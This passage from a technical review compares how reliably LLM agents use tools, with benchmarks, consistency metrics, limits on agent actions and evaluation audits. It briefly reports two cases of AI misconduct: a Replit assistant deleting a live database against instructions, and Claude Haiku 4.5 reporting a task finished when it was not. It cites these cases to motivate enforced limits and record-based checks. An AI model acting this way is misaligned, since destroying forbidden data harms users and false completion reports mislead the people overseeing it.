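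The share of successful repairs was broadly similar across the six sets. The table gives pass^5 and pass^9 in percent.

| Tools | Qwen3Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 4.6, 2.0 | 29.0, 26.6 | 29.6, 25.2 |
| Shell and small functions | 10.6, 9.4 | 30.4, 28.0 | 31.3, 28.3 |
| Shell and plain-English search | 5.1, 3.2 | 25.8, 23.5 | 31.4, 29.5 |
| Shell and hypothesis list | 4.0, 3.1 | 28.2, 26.5 | 31.5, 27.1 |
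| Shell and notes | 2.9, 1.7 | 26.8, 24.9 | 27.9, 24.9 |
| Python only | 1.6, 0.2 | 26.5, 24.9 | 28.3, 25.2 |

The small functions were the only addition that raised pass^k for all three models. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 4.7×" is the rise in Qwen's pass^9 from 2.0 to 9.4 percent. With ten runs, a task counts fully toward pass^9 if all ten succeed and one-tenth as much if nine do, so the task counts can be worked out from the published figures. Qwen solved one task in all ten runs with the shell alone and six with the small functions. Kimi went from 17 tasks to 18, and Claude from 16 to 18.

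Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for the two open models with 30 runs per task. Qwen's pass^9 rose from 2.7 to 8.7 percent, and Kimi's rose by 1.6 points. These runs used the same 65 tasks, so they mainly rule out luck in individual runs. On three other sets of coding problems, the small functions raised Qwen's pass^5 by 8 to 16 points and Kimi's by 0 to 4, which is some evidence that the gains don't depend on the choice of tasks.

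The researchers think the small functions made results more consistent by preventing errors in handling files and programs. With only a shell, Qwen averaged 3.11 of these errors per run, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Claude. The small functions cut Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. But calls aimed at the wrong file or location rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the functions check their arguments and report mistakes that a shell command lets through. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether fewer errors caused the more consistent results.

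The small functions made the stronger models, Kimi and Claude, more consistent but raised their input tokens by 20 percent. This increase occurred because both models had been combining several operations in one shell command and now spread them over more turns. Qwen rarely combined operations, and its input tokens fell by 32 percent.

Python-only agents were as consistent as shell agents or less so. Claude's pass^9 was the same as with the shell, Kimi's fell by 1.7 points, and Qwen no longer had any task that it solved in all ten runs. But the average run was 28 to 40 percent shorter with Python, falling from 77 steps to 46 for Qwen, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 80 to 55 for Claude. The paper's summary gives 41.6 percent fewer steps and 56.3 percent fewer tokens, but the step figure is close only to Qwen's result. Tokens fell mostly because the models reread the conversation fewer times,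 since Qwen and Kimi read about as much new output as before. Claude also stopped rewriting whole files several times before running them.

With plain-English search, agents read more varied parts of the software across repeated runs. They found more of the files that mattered, raising recall by 5 to 6 points, but precision fell by 5 to 10 points because they also opened more irrelevant ones. The finished repairs were hardly more varied than before, and Claude had its best pass^9 with this set of tools. An agent can therefore explore the software quite differently on each run and still succeed as consistently as one that doesn't.

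The notes and the hypothesis list had little effect. Models mostly used the notes to write down reasoning they would have done anyway, and they rarely recorded more than one hypothesis.

Xu and colleagues tested different ways of presenting the same abilities to an agent. All six designs count as free code, and none limited the agent to fixed calls. The agents with small functions kept the shell and could still do everything they could do before. The experiment therefore doesn't show that taking freedom away makes an agent more consistent.

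Software repair also differs from fetching data. The mistakes that the small functions prevented, such as broken edits, usually cause a visible error. A query that counts the same flight twice runs without an error, so a better-designed editing function wouldn't help. A fixed function with one tested definition of travel spending might help much more. The size of either effect is unknown, because none of the comparisons of direct calls and code in the earlier sections reports pass^k for both on the same data questions.

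### The same actions every time

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compares an agent's actions across runs using two measures of similarity, one for the order of the function calls and one for their arguments.

*Tool-sequence similarity* compares the lists of function names from two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose one run calls `get_team_members`, `get_expenses` and `get_budget_by_level`, and another makes only the first two calls. The lists differ by one deletion and the longer list has three calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

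*Argument consistency* compares the arguments at each step. It is the number of name-and-value pairs the two calls share, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both. If the employee is `emp_07` in both calls, but the quarter is `Q3` in one and `2026-Q3` in the other, the calls share one of three distinct pairs and score 0.33. Yagubyan averages both measures over all pairs of runs.

The study ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, totaling 1,140 runs. The tools were simulated functions that always returned the same output for the same input. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The agents' final messages matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time.

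Vague requests made agents less consistent. Argument consistency was 0.52 on tasks such as "What should I focus on this week?" and 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. A developer can therefore make an agent more consistent by asking a clearer question, without changing its tools.

Yagubyan also found that when a model's sequences on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent for other combinations of model and task. Argument consistency had no clear relation to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that low sequence similarity can warn of failures even when the right answers are unknown, and calls variation in arguments "benign".

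Both conclusions go further than the evidence. The scoring counts a run as wrong if it omits a required function, and an omitted function also lowers the sequence similarity, so part of the link between similarity and correctness comes from how they are measured. The finding about arguments depends on which arguments varied. Many of the differences were in search words and message text, and the scoring accepted anything that matched a loose pattern. On the travel question, changing `Q3` to `Q2` would make the answer wrong without changing the sequence of functions.

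Yagubyan recommends comparing the first two calls of each run with a reference, because 60 percent of the first differences between runs appeared in those calls. But easy tasks took about two calls on average and hard ones about three, so most runs had few later calls in which a first difference could appear. The models are also old, with none newer than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and all of them used only fixed calls.

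### When the action is a program

When an agent writes code, these measures don't show what its programs did. If it answers the travel question with one program, every run is a single call to `execute_code`, so sequence similarity is 1. The only argument is the text of the program, so renaming one variable is enough to reduce argument consistency to 0.

In programmatic tool calling, the harness can record the functions that each program calls. For 20 employees, the program in the first section makes 41 calls: one for the team list, 20 for expenses and 20 for budgets. A version that skips one employee makes 39, which gives a similarity of 0.95 even though the answer may be wrong. A version without the `category` condition makes the same 41 calls with the same arguments, so it scores 1 on both measures, but it incorrectly counts meals against the travel limit.

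Another option is to compare the code. Xu and colleagues used CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity between programs, to compare finished repairs. But programs that look different may do the same thing, such as a loop and a database query that return the same totals, and nearly identical programs may give different results because of one condition.

For data questions, the most useful way to compare two programs is probably to run both on the same records and compare the rows they select and the totals they compute. The test records should include awkward cases, such as a refund, an expense with two receipts and an employee with no travel. Programs that give the same results on all of these records are more likely to give the same results on next quarter's data, although both may still contain the same mistake.

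Code also has an advantage on repeated work that these scores don't measure. The variation occurs when the model writes the program. Once a developer has checked a program for the travel question, the company can save it and run it every quarter, and it will treat the same records the same way each time.

### Other parts of reliability

Safety engineers judge a system by more than whether it succeeds repeatedly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measures them with twelve scores.

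- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs agree in success, in the actions taken and in resources such as time and money.
- *Robustness* is how well an agent copes with tool failures, renamed or reordered data fields, and rewordings of the same request.
- *Predictability* has a narrow meaning here: whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- *Safety* combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the consequences are.

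A task's consistency score for success is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Eight successes in ten give 0.36, and five give 0. Ten failures give a perfect 1 because the agent always does the same thing, whereas pass^k gives that agent 0. The consistency score is useful for checking whether an agent's behavior is stable, and pass^k for checking whether anyone can rely on it.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Runs still differed because, even at zero, effects such as rounding in parallel computation can change a word and therefore what the agent does next.

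The agents usually chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied their order. Yagubyan found that both the functions and their order were fairly stable, but the tasks took only a few calls, so there was little to reorder. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a capable model varies more between runs because it can solve a task in more ways.

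Across two years of models, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where agents serve customers through fixed functions, but barely on GAIA, where agents could browse the web, run code and handle files to answer open-ended questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured nature may explain the difference. The comparison can't show whether freedom over tools makes agents less reliable, because the benchmarks also differ in tasks, difficulty and harness, and each was run with only one harness.

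Some developers have restricted an agent after finding a freer one too unreliable. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, July 2025) describes a system built at Apple that picks the better of two answers and can check facts on the web, run code and verify arithmetic. In the final version, the model answers set questions about each text, such as whether running code might help, and ordinary software uses its replies to decide which tools to run. Each tool runs at most once per text, with up to three searches per fact by default.

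Earlier prototypes left more of this to the model and had "substantial reliability issues", which made them less useful in practice. Findeis and colleagues give no figures for these prototypes. They tested models of the GPT-4o generation or older, and expected better models to make freer designs workable. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about current models, but it is a reason to compare a freer agent with a restricted one before choosing.

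### Limits on what an agent can do

Repeated tests estimate what an agent usually does, while a software-enforced limit on its actions holds even in a run that goes wrong. Instructions alone are not enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the programming company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete, the database would have rejected the command.

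With fixed calls, the developer can list every kind of action in advance. Agents in τ-bench's airline tasks can reach the database only through 13 functions, six of which change data. The functions enforce some of the airline's rules, such as rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The model has to apply other rules itself. For example, it must work out how many bags a customer has to pay for, and the booking function accepts the number it enters even if it's wrong.

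A short list of functions makes closer checks practical. *Think Before You Act* (2026) adds such checks for agents on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. It attaches 86 questions to the six functions that change data in the airline tasks, and the system can send a proposed change back to the agent before the change takes effect. A person can also easily approve a fixed call, because the request names one action and shows all its arguments.

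An agent's freedom also depends on which arguments its functions accept. With 20 employees and four quarters, `get_expenses` allows only 80 different valid calls. An email function accepts any text, and `query_database` accepts any SQL, so a developer who supplies `query_database` allows everything the database account permits.

A program that can call only the supplied functions keeps the same list of actions but can combine them in any number and order. The harness can check each call as the program makes it, as it would a direct call, but it also has to track their combined effect. Without a running total, a function that permits refunds of up to $100 will accept 500 of them in a loop, or $50,000 in all. Approval is also harder, because a person would have to read the program beforehand or approve the calls one by one, and few people will study the 300th request as carefully as the first.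 It is better for the program to print a list of proposed refunds, which a person approves and a separate fixed call carries out.

Free code has no such list of actions. A developer can check that the code is valid and look for forbidden commands, but the same deletion can be written in many ways, and no general method can predict everything a program will do from its text. The developer therefore has to set limits in the environment where the code runs, on which files it can open, which addresses it can contact, how long it can run and what its database account can change. An agent with read-only access to the expenses and no network access can run any query without altering a record or sending one elsewhere.

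If free code has to change data, people can review the changes instead of the code. Li and colleagues' benchmark compares the final state of the business's records with the required one and rejects wrong, missing or extra changes, whatever steps the agent took. A company could similarly run the agent's code on a copy of its database, look at the rows that changed, and then apply or discard the changes. Unlike the benchmark, the company has no expected result to compare them with, so someone still has to judge whether they are right. This kind of review also doesn't work for actions outside the database, such as sending an email, which nobody can take back.

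| | Fixed call | Program with supplied functions | Free code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software can check | The function and the form of its arguments | The same for every call, plus totals across calls | Access to files, networks and databases |
| What a person can approve | One action | A list of proposed actions | The changes made to a copy |
| What can still go wrong | A valid request for the wrong thing | Many valid requests that do harm together | Anything the permissions allow |

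How much checking is worthwhile depends on who acts on the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but would be unacceptable if its output took effect immediately. For example, a finance clerk who gets a wrong list of overspenders can check it against the receipts before writing to anyone. If the agent sends the emails itself, it accuses the wrong people before the clerk can check the list.

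## How freedom changes what an evaluation measures

Researchers who compare agents on hundreds of tasks need software to check most of the results. The software can match the agent's calls with an expected list, compare the agent's final answer with a known one, compare the system's records before and after the run, or ask another language model to judge the agent's work. Some of these methods stop working once an agent can do the same job in many ways.

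### Matching the calls

Call matching checks whether the model called the right function with the right arguments. It suits requests that allow only one correct action, such as booking a named room for a given hour, and it needs neither a working service nor a judge. Patel and colleagues scored both JSON and code this way.

Most data questions have several correct solutions. Suppose a manager asks whether anyone in engineering exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. The model writes a helper, `is_over`, that requests one person's expenses and budget limit and compares them. One program then checks the whole team:

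```python
results = [await is_over(person) for person in team]
print(any(results))
```

Another stops at the first overspender:

```python
answer = False
for person in team:
    if await is_over(person):
        answer = True
        break
print(answer)
```

If the 3rd, 11th and 18th of the 20 team members overspent, both programs print `True`. The first makes 41 calls, including the one for the team list, and the second makes seven. A checker that requires all 41 rejects the second program for 34 missing calls. A checker that requires the second program's seven calls and ignores extra ones accepts both. However, it rejects a program that starts from the bottom of the list, because that program's seven calls request three other people's expenses. All three programs are sure to share only the team list call, and a program that made only that call would retrieve no spending data.

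Call matching sometimes fails even when an agent is limited to fixed calls, because the agent can stop early. With free code there may be no function calls to match, because one SQL query can answer the question. Call logs are still useful for checking particular rules, for example that an agent never used the payment function.

### Checking the answer

A checker that tests only the answer accepts a correct one however the agent got it. But a program that wrongly counts meals as travel would also print `True` here, and a random guess would be right half the time. Asking for the names and amounts makes a lucky match much less likely.

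An agent can also report work that it hasn't done. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect research files in a "hub", a feature of the file-storage service Box. Without documentation, the model tried a different feature, got empty replies and then reported that it had finished. A checker that read only the final message would have passed the run.

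### Comparing records before and after

Agent-Diff catches such false reports by checking which records changed. It gives agents replicas of Box, Google Calendar, Slack (a messaging service) and Linear (a project tracker). The agents write code that sends requests to these replicas, but the benchmark doesn't score the code. It copies every table of records before and after each run, then lists the rows the agent added, deleted or changed. Each of the 224 tasks has conditions that this list must meet.

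In one task, Box holds two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis of 2001, one of them in the wrong folder. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy and add the tag `Latin_America` to the other if it mentions Argentina. There are two conditions, one for the deletion and one for the tag. Any change that no condition covers sets the whole task's score to zero, unless it affects only a field that the reviewers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last edit. The rule would score some possible runs like this:

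| What the agent did | Conditions met | Unexplained changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the misfiled copy and tagged the other | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Deleted the misfiled copy but forgot the tag | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Did both, and also deleted an unrelated file | 2 | 1 | 0 of 2 |

State comparison suits free code well because its result doesn't depend on how many programs the agent used or in what order it worked.

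Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. They reported both a score with partial credit and the share of tasks completed in full, and models can rank differently on the two. Without documentation, Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash with partial credit (74.9 versus 73.8) but completed fewer tasks in full (52 percent versus 67 percent).

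Comparing the state at the start and end misses anything the agent does and then undoes. An agent could make a confidential file public for a minute and then restore the setting. The replicas also leave out notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant to the evaluation. They may matter in a company, since an agent that creates a meeting by mistake and then deletes it may already have invited 300 people. State comparison also can't score the travel question, because an agent that answers it perfectly leaves the same records as an agent that does nothing.

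### Judgment by a model

A judge model can read any answer, program or log, so it can grade a model however much freedom that model has over its tools. It can also grade summaries and emails, which have no single correct wording. But judges make mistakes. On forum questions, for example, Ferrazzi and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators only 65 percent of the time.

Researchers can measure such mistakes by having people regrade a sample. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, annotators regraded 100 cases without knowing which model had produced each answer or what the judge had decided. Hiding both matters because an annotator who sees the judge's decision may simply agree with it.

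| Method | Fixed calls | Programs with supplied functions | Free code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching calls | Works if only one set of calls is correct | Needs a log of the program's calls and rejects valid shortcuts | Often has nothing to match |
| Checking the answer | Works if the right answer is known | The same | The same |
| Comparing records | Works for tasks that change records | The same | Works if the copies cover everything the code can change |
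| Judgment by a model | Works, with some wrong verdicts | The same, but the judge may have to understand a program | The same, with more code and output to understand |

### An audit of four benchmarks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) checked how often these methods give the wrong verdict. They ran Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on three other benchmarks. Three experts then read the complete record of each run, decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted, and settled any disagreements among themselves. The table shows how often their decision differed from the benchmark's.

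| Benchmark | Scoring method | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Comparing records and checking messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judgment by a model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Matching calls and comparing records | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judgment by a model | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The audit found the 20 percent disagreement for BFCL in the benchmark's fixed, rule-based checks. Patel and colleagues wrongly attribute it to a judge model and say that their own script avoids the problem. Their script does avoid some of the faults, since it ignores punctuation and doesn't compare records, but it can still inherit wrong reference answers, as they acknowledge.

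Many of BFCL's wrong verdicts came from comparing too much. The checker could fail a run over a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request. It could also end a run before the agent could correct itself. In a group of 50 longer tasks, BFCL failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final records didn't match. Some of those 20 were real failures, such as a missing action, but Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say how many.

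On τ²-bench, the checks failed eight successful runs and passed three unsuccessful ones. In one of the eight, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and correctly answered $708. The run failed because the agent's message didn't contain "1628", a total that included the canceled flights. (The audit lists this under retail tasks, although it is about an airline.) In one of the three unsuccessful runs that passed, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without processing either return. The run passed because the benchmark's expected outcome was unchanged records.

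LiveMCPBench's judge adds another kind of error. For each task, one call to the judge model lists the key points a good run should cover, and a second call applies the list. The judge writes a new list each time, so it can grade the same work by different criteria. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same agent, its score ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the agent had the same 69 percent chance of passing each of the 95 tasks, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, so the scores varied about as much as if no task were reliably easier than another. Some of this variation came from the agent, which behaved differently from run to run.

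The audit is limited too. It tested one agent per benchmark, and the review took 89 hours in total, which is less than four minutes per expert per task if all three experts read every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues also promote their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. It compares records first and uses a judge only for qualities such as clear communication, and the judge can't pass a run that failed the comparison.

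Tool-Veritas agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5 percent. In all 19 disagreements, it marked a successful run as a failure. Even so few errors can distort a comparison between models if some models are affected more than others, and the average error rate doesn't show whether they are. According to the experts, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each completed 66 of the 70 tasks, but Tool-Veritas credited MiniMax with only 62. The experts placed GPT-4o-mini two tasks behind Sonnet, but Tool-Veritas placed it eight behind.

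### Right answers without the tools

An agent can also pass a test of tool use without using any tools. When models in Patel and colleagues' fan-out test named the most populous countries from memory, the scoring script counted the answer as correct. A model that relied on the functions couldn't have answered, because they only returned the arguments it gave them.

A log shows whether the agent called a function, but not whether it used the result. A better test is to change the data so that an agent answering from memory would be wrong. For example, the test database could give France 20 million people, and an agent that reads the database would rank France lower by population. Private or invented records have the same effect.

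Researchers can also ask the questions with the tools switched off. Suppose a model answers 40 percent correctly without tools and 70 percent with them. If it still answers the original 40 percent correctly, then with tools it gains another 30 percent, out of the 60 percent it got wrong without them. Its success rate on the questions that test the tools is therefore 50 percent, not 70.

A model can properly answer some questions from memory, such as what the capital of France is, but it needs a search to answer a question about last quarter's travel expenses. *Making Every Tool Call Count* therefore labels whether an answer is correct separately from whether the tool use was necessary, which also helps identify agents that make pointless calls.

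Models can memorize both the facts a service contains and how the service works. Box introduced hubs in July 2025, after the training cutoff of most models tested in Agent-Diff. Without documentation, the models averaged 54.1 on the 13 tasks involving hubs and 73.1 on the other 35 Box tasks. Documentation raised the average by 19.0 points on the hub tasks and 3.4 on the others. A high score on a familiar service may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent will use a company's internal functions.

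### One model, two scores

The harness can change a score even more than the scoring method does. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, runs some models in two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the model maker's own memory features. For OpenAI's models, it keeps their hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations.

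In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in the adapted harness and 70.3 percent in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller breakdown for the previous model, from September.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
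|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The headline comparison of 62.7 with 99.9 percent uses the best result from each harness, at different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, the model scored higher and cost less than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness.

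OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI reports scores only for both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

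ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it tests all models under the same conditions, and believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with this minimal interface. A common harness can also leave more room to measure progress. Astra's score rose by 7.6 points from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 in the standard harness, while the adapter left almost no room for improvement.

But the same harness can handicap one model more than another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested the models through an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

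OpenAI argues that its models should keep their reasoning during tests because they do so in training and in its products. A score measured this way is more relevant to a customer who will use the model in that setup. However, a company that chooses its own harness can also tune it to the test, and the score then partly reflects its engineers' work. That is less of a worry here, because retained reasoning and summaries are general features that any developer can switch on.

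ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra write and run code in a third harness, PRO-LONG. For a maze game, the model wrote a small code library that planned routes, predicted where the guards would move and checked its predictions. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

ARC Prize said in September that it would report the standard and adapted results with clear labels. However, its *Results* table lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. The scores are 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 and 99.95 percent for GPT-6, an apparent gain of 92 points. The gain in the standard harness was 55 points.

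The Provider Adapter gave Astra no new tools for playing the games, but it changed the score more than adding code execution changed most scores in the earlier experiments. If researchers move an agent to another harness and let it write code at the same time, they can't tell which change mattered.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of direct calls and code keeps as much else as possible the same and reports the rest.

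| Condition | Keep the same | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Records, filters and limits on results | Any source that only one agent can reach |
| Documentation | Descriptions of functions and their outputs | How much each agent receives |
| Harness | Handling of reasoning and long conversations | Name, version and settings |
| Model calls and tokens | A limit on spending or time | Calls, tokens, cost and time used |
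| Retries | The number allowed | Success on the first try and after retries |
| Runs | The number per task | The average, the spread and pass^k |
| Silent errors | Test records with known answers | Wrong answers that came without a warning |

Data access comes first because it can outweigh every other factor, as it did in FinRetrieval, where only some of the agents could use the database behind the questions. Documentation matters less on average, but it can still decide a close comparison. In Agent-Diff, a description of the relevant service raised the share of completed tasks by 7.0 points. Adding descriptions of the other three services sometimes hurt performance. On Linear tasks, it left GPT-OSS-120B 14.9 points below its score with no documentation.

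Giving both agents the same limit on model calls favors the one that writes code, because a single program can make hundreds of function calls. A strict token limit also favors code, because the results of direct calls fill the context window. But using fewer tokens is one of code's real advantages, so removing it from the comparison would also be misleading. A better approach is to run both agents at several spending limits and report the score at each. If code reaches 70 percent for 10 cents a task and direct calls need 40 cents to match it, a developer can see that the extra freedom saves 30 cents a task at that score.

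Retries can hide how often the first attempt fails, so they need a separate count. Tool-Veritas, for example, lets an agent correct a failed call and separately records success before and after the correction.

Running each agent more times makes it possible to detect smaller differences between agents. With the standard deviation of 5.4 points on LiveMCPBench, two single runs of the same agent would differ by at least ten points about one time in five. Averaging 15 runs of each agent would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about two points, but that estimate applies only to those 95 tasks.

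Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how often they give wrong answers without warning. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 20, the first agent reports an error on 18 and answers two wrongly, while the second answers all 20 wrongly. The first agent's user knows which 18 questions to ask again, but the second agent's user would have to check all 100 answers to find the wrong ones. An evaluation should therefore count wrong answers and reported failures separately.
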